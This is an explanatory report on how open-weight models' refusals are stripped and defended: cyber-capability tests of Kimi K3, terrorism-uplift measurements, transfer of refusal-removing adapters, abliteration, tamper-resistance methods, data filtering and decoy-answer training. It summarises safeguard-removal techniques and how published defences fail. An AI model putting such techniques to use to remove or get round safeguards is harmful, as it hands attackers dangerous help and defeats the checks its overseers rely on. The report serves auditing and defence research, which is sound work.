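In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or carry out offensive operations, so removing its refusals would probably give attackers little extra help with cyberattacks. The main limit on what an attacker could do with it was skill.

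The institutes measured that skill with two tests. The first used 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack without human help.

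How much that kind of success helps depends heavily on the user. It saves an expert perhaps 20 hours of work. It gives a person with no security training an ability they did not have, though an unreliable one. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers had built in a route for the attack, and the model started with access to the network.

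Other tests of Chinese open models had similar results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models used for comparison. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the same model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

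For such models, an ordinary test of the intact version already gives a fair idea of what a version without refusals could do in cybersecurity. An auditor learns more by removing refusals in areas where the model refuses firmly, as gpt-oss did in biology.

### A comparison with web search

A test of uplift needs a baseline, and for written answers the obvious one is a search engine. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit, used this baseline in a pilot published in July 2026. It sent text prompts based on terrorist uses of AI to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt got one answer, with no follow-up questions.

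Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the pilot, reports that the models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives the figure as 32%.

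These numbers give a rough estimate of how far compliance overstates help. If the models fully refused 57% of requests, they gave some other response to 43%. They gave usable responses to 32% of all requests, so about a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals gave no usable help, even by the pilot's own grading.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their refusals removed. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%, which Tech Against Terrorism presents as the worst case. These rates measure willingness to answer. The press release omits how many of the two models' answers were usable and how often the original models complied, so the rates can't show how much more help users got because the refusals were removed.

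Intact models must have given most of the usable help. If every model received the same number of prompts, the two models with refusals removed produced about 7% of the responses. Even if all of those were usable, the other 25 models must have given usable help in at least about 27% of theirs. Falcon3, one of the two models that ranked safest, is open-weight, and its ranking applies only to the version with its refusals intact.

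According to the press release, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user gave research as the reason for the same request. The 42% is a rate of compliance, and some of those answers may have been useless. DW sets it beside the 32% of responses that were usable, as if research prompts had raised that figure by ten points.

The search comparison is a real advance over counting refusals. For a given prompt, the organisation ran equivalent web searches automatically, gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. By its count, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. This count gives little indication of how often a user would get such an answer.

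The result also depends on how good the automated search was, since a weak search would make any model look helpful. Who judged the answers matters just as much, because a confident but wrong answer about a weapon is no help, and recognising one takes expertise. The press release doesn't say who or what graded the responses, or whether specialists in the relevant weapons checked them. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that models often comply with such requests, but weaker evidence that the answers would work.

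Its prompts were also only in English and covered just 26 of the 151 misuses on the organisation's list. Refusal rates varied widely by subject, from about 80% for explosives to about a third for some other weapons, so a different selection of misuses could have given a very different average. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because real users can ask follow-up questions. That is reasonable for how often models will answer, but the figure could overstate how much the answers help if the graders accepted wrong ones.

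Comparing texts also doesn't show what people do with them. To test directly how much removing refusals helps people, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to use the model with refusals removed, the original model or only a search engine. Experts would then mark the volunteers' work without knowing which they had used. For dangerous subjects, the researchers would have to use harmless stand-in tasks or keep the work under strict control.

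The specialists DW interviewed disagree mainly about what counts as help. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, points out that a would-be attacker can fairly easily find bomb-making information without AI, and he doubts that AI will make attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most of the information eventually, but he thinks models change how quickly and easily people get it. He worries more about a chatbot that acts as a coach. The pilot collected only one reply to each prompt, so it could hardly measure coaching.

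Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that attackers use AI, but measuring how much it helped would require knowing what each attacker would have managed without it.

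## Do findings about one model carry over to another?

Most results so far come from a few dozen models, and an auditor usually has to judge a different one. An adapter made for one model may also remove refusals from related models that its maker never worked with. Even if it doesn't, somebody may be able to make a new adapter for them just as easily. An auditor therefore also needs to know whether a finding such as "this model's refusals are hard to remove" holds for the next release.

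### What it means for an adapter to be portable

An adapter is portable if it works on a model other than the one its maker trained it for. It has to fit the new model's matrices. Even then, its effect may not carry over, because the maker tuned the changes to the original model's internal activity, which may differ from the new model's.

| Where the adapter goes | Does the same file fit? | What might stop it working |
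|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | Yes | Nothing |
| A copy that someone has fine-tuned | Yes | The fine-tuning may have changed what the adapter relies on |
| A compressed copy | Depends on the compression | Rounding errors or missing parts |
| A later release | Only if the developer kept the architecture | New training |
| A different architecture | No, it needs converting | Different layers, widths and vocabulary |

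An adapter works the same way on every identical copy of a model, because the same weights plus the same changes give the same model, so one published adapter can serve everyone who downloads that model. Much of the evidence on moving adapters between models that aren't identical comes from ordinary adapters, which teach a model a task, and protective ones, which make it refuse more.

### Copies and updates of the same model

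Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, made one protective adapter for each of five chat models and reused it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. The fine-tuning, for tasks such as sorting news articles, had raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) by 7.7 percentage points on average. Adding the adapter lowered it by 11.48 points and left accuracy on the tasks almost unchanged. The reduction ranged from 17.5 to 26 points in the smallest Qwen model, but only from 2.8 to 7.7 in Llama-3-8B. The team also used a few examples to readjust the adapter's strength for each version, so the adapter was not exactly the same each time.

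A chat model is an updated copy of a base model, and some protective adapters trained on the base model work on the chat model without any adjustment. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained adapters on base models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using AI-written advice and stories in which an AI follows a set of written principles. They subtracted a second adapter, trained on similar text without moral content, from each of these and loaded the result onto the chat version. Two multi-message attacks had succeeded at least 95% of the time against the Qwen chat model. The adapter increased the share of these attacks that the model withstood by about 30 percentage points.

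Adapters trained directly on the chat versions did about as well overall as transferred ones. They were better against attacks spread over several messages but often weakened the model's other abilities more. Transferred adapters had a drawback too, as the Qwen model with one refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

The same experiment suggests that an effect that weakens a model's defenses can also carry over to another model. Loaded by itself, the adapter trained on harmless text without moral content made the Qwen chat model easier to attack in five of the six single-message tests. The success rate of one attack, which repeatedly rewords its request, rose from 44% to nearly 100%. Nobody had designed that adapter to remove refusals.

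Adapters for removing refusals are usually trained on a chat model. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Snooze, You Lose* that such an adapter has nothing to remove from a base model without refusals. For an auditor, it therefore matters more whether findings about a chat model carry over to a fine-tuned copy of it or to its next release.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, imitated a series of updates by training Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then on Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. After each stage they loaded an adapter made for the original model and ran MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model, but always better than no adapter. It did best after the last stage, when the model had had the most extra training, so the kind of update may matter more than the amount. These updates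 were mild, because the architecture stayed the same.

Community reports from 2024 describe refusal-removing adapters working across two closely related Llama releases, but without rigorous testing. If these adapters behave like the ordinary ones in Xu's experiment, one made for an old release could still remove some of a new release's refusals. Even if the old adapter failed completely, the new release would have little protection, because somebody could train another. Xu and colleagues say that retraining an ordinary adapter takes roughly four hours on a single data-centre chip.

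Compressed copies matter because many people can't run a large model at full size. The simplest kind of compression stores each weight less precisely. The matrices keep their shapes, so an adapter still fits, and the weights differ from the originals only by rounding errors. Arazzi and colleagues note that this kind of compression lets people train adapters for models of more than 70 billion weights on consumer hardware, so adapters can work with compressed weights. This doesn't show that an adapter made for the full model keeps its whole effect on a compressed copy, but an auditor can find out by testing that copy.

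Other kinds of compression change the model more. Pruning removes parts of it, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes adapters for image generators as tied to their original model and therefore hard to move to pruned or distilled versions. It offers a way to convert them. Language models may behave differently, but an adapter can't act on a layer that pruning has removed.

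### Moves between architectures

A new version of a model can have a different architecture from the previous one. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers than the old one. Three out of four of those layers use a different kind of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. The vocabulary is also larger and numbered differently, and much of the old adapter has nothing to attach to in the new model.

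Width, the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, also limits transfer. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports on safety vectors, which are patterns in a model's activity that its developers can strengthen to make it refuse more. A safety vector can move only between models of equal width, and the only two in the study were Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each became safer with the other's vector, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own. However, both models come from the same developer and generation, which makes them a favourable case for transfer.

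When the shapes differ, the adapter must be converted. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports converting ordinary adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without further training. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for a protective adapter moved between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike a LoRA, this adapter acted on a model's internal activity, so a converter put the new model's activity into the form the adapter was made for, then converted the adapter's changes back. Only the new model had to run while it was answering.

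On 2,000 harmful prompts, the converted adapter cut attack success in the larger model from 36.85% to 20.40%. An adapter trained directly on that model cut it only to 28.55%. In the other direction, the converted adapter cut attack success in the smaller model from 31.3% to 16.4%, while the model's own adapter cut it further, to 12.2%. The converted adapters also made both models refuse more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Of 221 such requests, the larger model refused 10 instead of 3, and the smaller one 32 instead of 7.

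An adapter file made for one architecture won't work on another, but the behaviour it produces can sometimes still be transferred. An auditor can therefore reasonably rule out direct loading. Conversion is harder to rule out, although these two models are from the same family, and success between them is weak evidence about less similar pairs. A protective adapter is also only a rough guide to a refusal-removing one. Both change how readily a model refuses, but a refusal-removing adapter has to interfere with refusals that the new model's developer trained separately.

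### Are newer releases harder to strip?

Newer models might resist stripping better than older ones, since developers keep working on safety training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, two from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. Young edited all ten models under the same limits, then gave them 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing. An automatic judge labelled the refusals. A model counted as harder to strip if it still refused more of the prompts after editing.

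Refusals were sometimes harder to remove from newer releases than from older ones, and sometimes easier. The newer model kept between 26 points less refusal than the older one and 37 points more, depending on the pair of models and the broad type of edit.

Tests of intact models can mislead auditors about how well refusals survive editing. In the Mistral pair, the older model refused 55.7% of the prompts when intact and the newer one 73.6%, but after the edits their refusal rates were never more than five points apart. In the OLMo pair, the intact models refused almost equally often (83% and 84%), but after one type of edit the newer model's refusal rate was 37 points higher. An auditor's conclusion about whether newer models resist stripping would therefore have depended on which pair they studied. The result within a pair could also change with the type of edit, so one failed attempt is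 not good evidence that a model is resistant.

The choice of prompts mattered as much. Young took 772 prompts from public test sets and compiled the other 200, which ask for malicious code. After one type of edit, the newer Gemma model still refused more of the code prompts than the older one, by 49.3 percentage points, but fewer of the public prompts, by 6.8 points. Combining all 972 prompts gives an increase of 4.7 points, which describes neither set well.

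These comparisons are fairly noisy. Young ran each edit of the larger models only once. When Young repeated the runs on the smallest pair, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 points, and once by 25. Only the OLMo increase clearly exceeded that variation under both of Young's estimates of it. Nobody checked the judge's labels by hand, and the models answered with their reasoning switched off.

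Each edit also had a fixed budget, so the results don't show how many refusals a longer attempt could remove. Four of eight stripped versions that other people had published refused less often than Young's best version of the same model. A high leftover refusal rate in the study is therefore an upper limit on the rate a better attempt would leave.

Five pairs are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in size, architecture and training as well as age. But they do show that an auditor cannot skip a new release just because its predecessor was easy, or hard, to strip of refusals. Young also cites a study of 24 open models in which the effect of abliteration depended on the particular model rather than its size.

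### Screening an adapter by its weights

Auditors also have to assess adapters made by other people, often with a vague description or none. Running an adapter on test prompts takes time, and its maker may have guessed which prompts an auditor will use. An auditor can instead look for signs of the adapter's purpose in its weights.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 adapters for one Llama model of 3 billion weights. Ten were ordinary, eight came from training the model to prefer harmful answers, six from training it to prefer unhelpful ones, ten from direct calculation instead of training, and four from a pilot. For each adapter, Paul measured how large its changes were, how they were spread out, and how closely their directions matched those of ordinary adapters. A simple classifier then learned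 to tell the groups apart.

It correctly classified all 11 unseen adapters as ordinary or altered. It also distinguished training for harmfulness from training for unhelpfulness, although the two differed only in their examples. The direction of the changes was the most useful clue, while their size mostly reflected how long training lasted.

The classifier's score was also somewhat related to behaviour. Models with the harmfulness adapters complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful instructions, against 11.2% for those with ordinary adapters. Across 24 adapters, the score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72. Most of that correlation came from the gap between ordinary and altered adapters, so the score was a poor guide to how harmful a suspicious adapter would be.

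Screening failed completely when the adapters came from a different process. A classifier that had learned from trained adapters rated every calculated adapter as less suspicious than every altered adapter made by training, so an auditor using it would have missed the calculated ones. The calculated adapters also made the model produce gibberish, which may partly explain the failure. Paul doesn't know whether working adapters from other processes would be misranked in the same way.

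Even the perfect scores may not be reliable, because some groups had only two test examples. The experiment covered one small model and only two kinds of matrix in each layer. Paul had also made every adapter with a single clear aim, whereas a real adapter might teach medicine and weaken refusals at the same time. For now, the scores can help auditors decide which adapters to test first, but a clean score is not a good reason to skip testing.

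### Restoring refusals

An organisation may want to keep an adapter's expertise but remove its effect on safety. It could retrain the adapter with examples of refusal, but it seldom has the original training data, and training on refusals alone can damage the expertise. Arazzi and colleagues built a "translator", a separate program that takes an adapter's weights and returns a version that refuses harmful requests. They trained it on pairs of adapters for the same subject, one trained with safety examples and one without.

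They tested it on seven models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion weights, and on adapters for eight subjects, such as medicine, law and chemistry. The average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%. The treated adapters retained 88% of their knowledge, measured by how closely their answers to harmless questions resembled the earlier ones, and their accuracy fell by 3.7 points. An attack based on repeatedly rewording requests still succeeded 27.9% of the time.

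The results were weaker on 14 adapters that third parties had published. Twelve improved, but across 1,000 misuse prompts the share of coherent harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. The other two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Answers to 207 prompts changed from harmful to safe, while answers to 61 changed from safe to harmful.

Five of the 14 were refusal-removing adapters made for chat models, and the team tested them on base models. With one of them, harmful answers fell from 80% to 42%. Since the base models had no refusals of their own, the experiment shows that the translator can add refusals to such an adapter, but not how well a chat model would recover its original ones.

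This remedy also has limited portability, because each model needs its own translator, and a chat model needs a different one from its base. Within one model, the correction that made one subject's adapter safe had almost nothing in common with the correction for another subject (a similarity of 0.028, where 1 means identical). That may help explain why a single protective adapter, like the one Wang and colleagues reused on fine-tuned copies, gives only modest gains in some models. The translator worked better on new subjects. Leaving a subject out of its training raised attack success by 0.7 to 6.7 points, as scored by one of the automatic judges.

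The translator also does not protect against a publisher who plans for it. Arazzi's team altered one adapter to cancel out the translator's effect. After the translator was applied, the model answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% when the adapter had not been altered. The alteration left a recognisable pattern in the weights, but the team did not build a detector for it. They recommend using the translator to reduce risk, not as a guarantee.

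### Retesting the combined model

To learn what a particular model will do with a particular adapter, an auditor has to load the adapter and run the tests again, because neither screening nor restoration measures this. The auditor also has to run the same prompts on the model alone as a baseline. Young's results suggest using prompts from more than one source and at least two automatic judges, and having people check a sample of the answers the judges disagree on. Young estimates that checking 100 disagreements would measure an error rate of about 10% to within 6 percentage points.

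A person should also read some of the output. When Paul's calculated adapters reduced the model to repeating fragments, one automatic judge labeled 99.4% of its responses unsafe. A stronger model checked 300 of them and classified none as harmful. The tests must also match the suspected problem. The adapters trained for unhelpfulness raised compliance with harmful instructions by only 4 points, so they would have looked nearly normal on a test of harmful requests.

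An organisation that uses one model with 20 adapters has 20 combinations to test, plus 190 pairs if its staff can load two adapters at once. Every update to the model makes all 210 results out of date. Since nobody will test everything, it makes sense to start with adapters that come from unknown publishers or have suspicious weights, on the models with the most hazardous knowledge. The next step is to test adapters on close relatives of the models they were made for, since they will probably fit and may keep some of their effect.

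## Can safeguards survive modification?

An auditor would have far fewer combinations to retest if a model's safeguards survived changes to its weights. Researchers call this tamper resistance and have tried to achieve it in three ways. Most try to make refusal hard to remove. Others expect refusal to fail and try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, so that removing refusal exposes little. A 2026 proposal leaves the knowledge in and trains the model to give wrong answers once someone removes its refusals.

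### Making refusal hard to remove

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing with the weights it has at that moment. Nothing in it rewards refusing after someone has changed those weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, added that goal with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model to be harmful. The developer then measures how dangerous the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. In simplified form, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

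a × danger(attack(θ)) + b × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, damage(θ) is its loss of ordinary ability, and a and b set how much each goal counts. Without the second term, a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the model with random numbers.

Whether a safeguard survives modification depends a good deal on how the developer measures danger. With one measure, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated fine-tuning, and the attack then recovered, whereas with another it eventually disrupted the whole attack. A tester who stopped after a few steps could have mistaken the weaker version for a success.

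Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps but wouldn't use a large fraction of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch. They tried up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of steps.

Outside testers have been less impressed by defences of this kind. Casper and colleagues write that the people who develop them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent teams have found that even the best give way after several hundred steps. (One step can cover several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look.)

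Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless text to deliberate attacks on refusal. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with a published defence, including TAR. For each model and attack, the team tried many variations and kept the most harmful result, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, one attack cut a Qwen model's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would probably be little help with anything difficult.

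Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered Llama's worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. Some of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

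StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are compliant, specific and convincing. A score of 0.74 therefore shows that a tampered model gave answers that sounded complete, but it doesn't show whether they would work. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though preliminary runs on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

The team also applied seven published defences to three models, in case the ready-made versions were unrepresentative. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but when the same attack was run at full strength, every model with a tuned defence scored 0.82 or higher. Defences like these may stop weak attacks, but developers of open-weight models have to plan for strong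 ones too.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported in May, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, that defences built against fine-tuning also failed against edits that need no training. The team then added abliteration to the simulated attacks, a method they call abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), and applied it on top of TAR. The table gives the share of harmful requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer.

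| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR alone did fairly little against abliteration. Only the layered defence did comparatively well against both, but a model that answers 43% or 67% of harmful requests is still not safe. TAR again reduced capability, lowering the same model's MMLU accuracy from 68% to 47.4%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences which suppress a behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in place will remain easy to exploit.

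### Keeping the knowledge out

Data filtering removes hazardous text before a model can learn from it. The fullest test so far is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without text on hazardous biology. To filter the data, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject. The strongest filter removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining and kept the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

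On WMDP biology questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit-breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. It did about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights.

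Later studies had similar results in other settings. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at modelling viruses without harming their performance on other proteins, at every size from 35 million to 3 billion weights. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Their model of one billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. However, the model was small, and medicine was only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

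Even after filtering, a prompt or a search tool can supply information that the weights lack. Adding circuit-breaking protected O'Brien's intact models against this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it passages containing the answers.

It is unclear how much of a filter's benefit is lost when the model can search online. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model that knows no virology may also be worse at searching for it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

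Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which found an implementation of filtering ineffective in that model. They suspect the details of the filter matter a great deal, and say comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much text they removed. Other research they review suggests that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic within one. It is unclear whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending a computer network.

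Hazardous passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the useful text or keep the hazardous text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens for this reason.

### Why a filter can't do the same for refusal

If removing the right text from pretraining can keep out virology, adding the right text might also make refusal permanent. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model's developers had added safety measures to pretraining one at a time: removing unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, labelling text as harmful or safe, and adding examples of refusal.

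Each version got 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after an edit to its refusal direction. The version with only filtering lost many of its refusals after the edit. So did the version with filtering and rewriting, although it had refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit. The version with all four measures refused most harmful prompts before and after the edit. Agnihotri and colleagues think the combination spreads safety signals more widely through the model, so removing one direction removes fewer of them.

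They also conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile measure. That fits the rest of the evidence, but none of the six versions had only refusal training, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The edit may also have been weak. It removed no refusals from Qwen3, which the study included for comparison, although other researchers have removed refusals from Qwen3 models. The best version might be less robust against a better edit. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from the same safety-pretraining project did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

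So filtering gave lasting protection against dangerous biological knowledge but not against compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training text. A model can't work out from unrelated text, such as recipes and case law, which mutation changes how a virus spreads. If the relevant papers were left out, an attacker has to put back many separate facts.

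A model learns to follow instructions from millions of harmless examples, and answering a dangerous request is the same behaviour applied to a different subject. This behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts or come from a small set of documents, so a developer can't prevent it by removing them from the training data. An attacker only has to extend the existing behaviour to dangerous requests, which may be why so little fine-tuning is enough to remove refusals.

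Removing text about harm may even weaken refusal, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to decline it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick with prompts. They acknowledge that all of this is still a hypothesis that fits a handful of results.

### Making a stripped model's answers useless

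Another idea is to give the attacker wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried a simple version by mixing false documents about biological threats into the last phase of pretraining. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped the models guess.

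*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) had more success by tying the false answers to the removal of refusals. Like ART, the method simulates abliteration during training, but it trains the altered model to give fluent answers that contain a critical mistake. Separate training objectives keep the intact model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary questions as before.

A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn such a split. Russinovich trained a model to write a fixed marker phrase only when it was in the simulated stripped state. The intact model then wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses, and the stripped model wrote it in 99.98%. When he taught the phrase in the ordinary way, the intact model wrote it in 78.31% of responses and the stripped model in 0.14%.

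Russinovich applied the full method to eight models from five families, then stripped the refusals from each one afresh. Seven models met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defence. In the eighth model, only 20% of answers were fatally flawed.

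The judge was a language model. A specialist checked a sample of its verdicts and confirmed about 86% of the fatal flaws, but also found flaws that the judge had missed in both defended and undefended models. Correcting for these errors roughly halves the estimated benefit.

A high rate of flawed answers is not enough to stop an attacker who can ask repeatedly and compare the results. Russinovich used 24 requests per model to measure how often pooling many answers produced a complete and correct procedure.

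| Model | Fatally flawed answers, without → with the defence | Complete procedures recovered despite the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 90% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% → 51% | 63% |

Outside information weakens the defence too. When the simulated attacker also had hazardous answers from another model, the share of fatally flawed answers for Qwen3-14B fell from 83% to about 30%. The defence also does nothing against someone who uses a prompt to get past the intact model's refusals, because the false answers appear only after the weights are edited.

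The usual measurements would not detect this. In most comparisons, the stripped models' StrongREJECT scores were close to those of undefended ones, because the wrong answers looked just as good. WMDP scores did not fall either, because the models keep the knowledge. A defended model would therefore have about as wide a safety gap as an undefended one, even if most of its answers were worthless. Conversely, an auditor who strips a defended model and has experts mark its answers may conclude that it knows little chemistry. To find out what it knows, the auditor would need a copy from before the decoy training.

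The main objection is that the method deceives people who mean no harm. Someone might edit a model to stop it refusing questions about Taiwan, or download an edited copy without knowing its history, and then get confident falsehoods about chemistry. Russinovich accepts this objection and says that any release would need a warning in the model's documentation and some signal of where a copy came from. The method can still work against attackers after the warning is published, because an attacker who knows that many answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones. But the warning protects only the people who read it, and it may be missing from a copy that has been shared several times.

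The falsehoods also slightly affect answers about ordinary laboratory protocols. The defended models answered these questions correctly about one percentage point less often than before while intact, and about three points less often when stripped. The effect was larger in the intact gpt-oss-20b, which gave a specific wrong answer about five points more often.

A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than a right one, both for the person following it and for people nearby. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were judged potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% for the natural errors of undefended models. He has released none of the defended models and does not consider the method ready for deployment.

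### What an audit could claim, and for how long

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. An audit can therefore show only how much effort a safeguard withstood, and the claim lasts only until somebody makes a greater effort.

For hardened refusals, an auditor could state that the model kept refusing a given share of harmful requests after specified attacks of a specified strength. The claim would not cover what the model knows. It may also not hold for long, since Russinovich reports that stripped versions of practically every popular model appear within days of release. Once one stripped copy is published, anyone who can run the model can avoid the refusals. A narrower claim about accidental weakening of safeguards might hold for longer. In TamperBench, one of the defended Llama models had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after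 fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The benefit is modest, but it extends to users who fine-tune a model without intending to remove its safeguards.

Filtering supports the stronger claim that the model lacks a body of knowledge and that a stated amount of retraining failed to supply it. This claim would cover every adapter or edit that only removes refusals, including future ones, because none of them adds the missing facts. The auditor would have to run the retraining test, since "we filtered the data" is weak evidence after gpt-oss, and would also have to ask what the filter was for. The filters that Reflection AI used for Beam, for example, don't support a claim about biology.

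In the University of Oxford's announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper he co-wrote is more careful, and auditors should follow it instead. It calls 10,000 training steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and O'Brien and colleagues needed only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips for their attacks. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and really hazardous text would need rarer expertise. If they are right, the filtering could hold for months or years against most people, but for much less time against a state laboratory. Any claim that it holds would also need a date, because later search tools could give the model the information its weights lack.

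If a model gives decoy answers, an auditor could claim that, in the fields tested, a stated share of the stripped model's hazardous answers would fail for an attacker with no better source. The claim no longer holds if an undefended copy of the model becomes public, so Russinovich proposes the method only for first releases. The claim also loses most of its value once people can download another model with as much knowledge and no decoys. That might take a few months for a model well ahead of its open-weight rivals. For a model like Beam, whose closest rivals have about as much knowledge, the claim would have been worth little on the day of release.

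## Who can act once stripped models are in circulation?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so limiting the spread of stripped versions falls to others, including the people who modify models, the platforms that distribute the files, and the services that run models for paying customers. What each can do depends partly on how many copies exist and who holds them.

### Counting the copies

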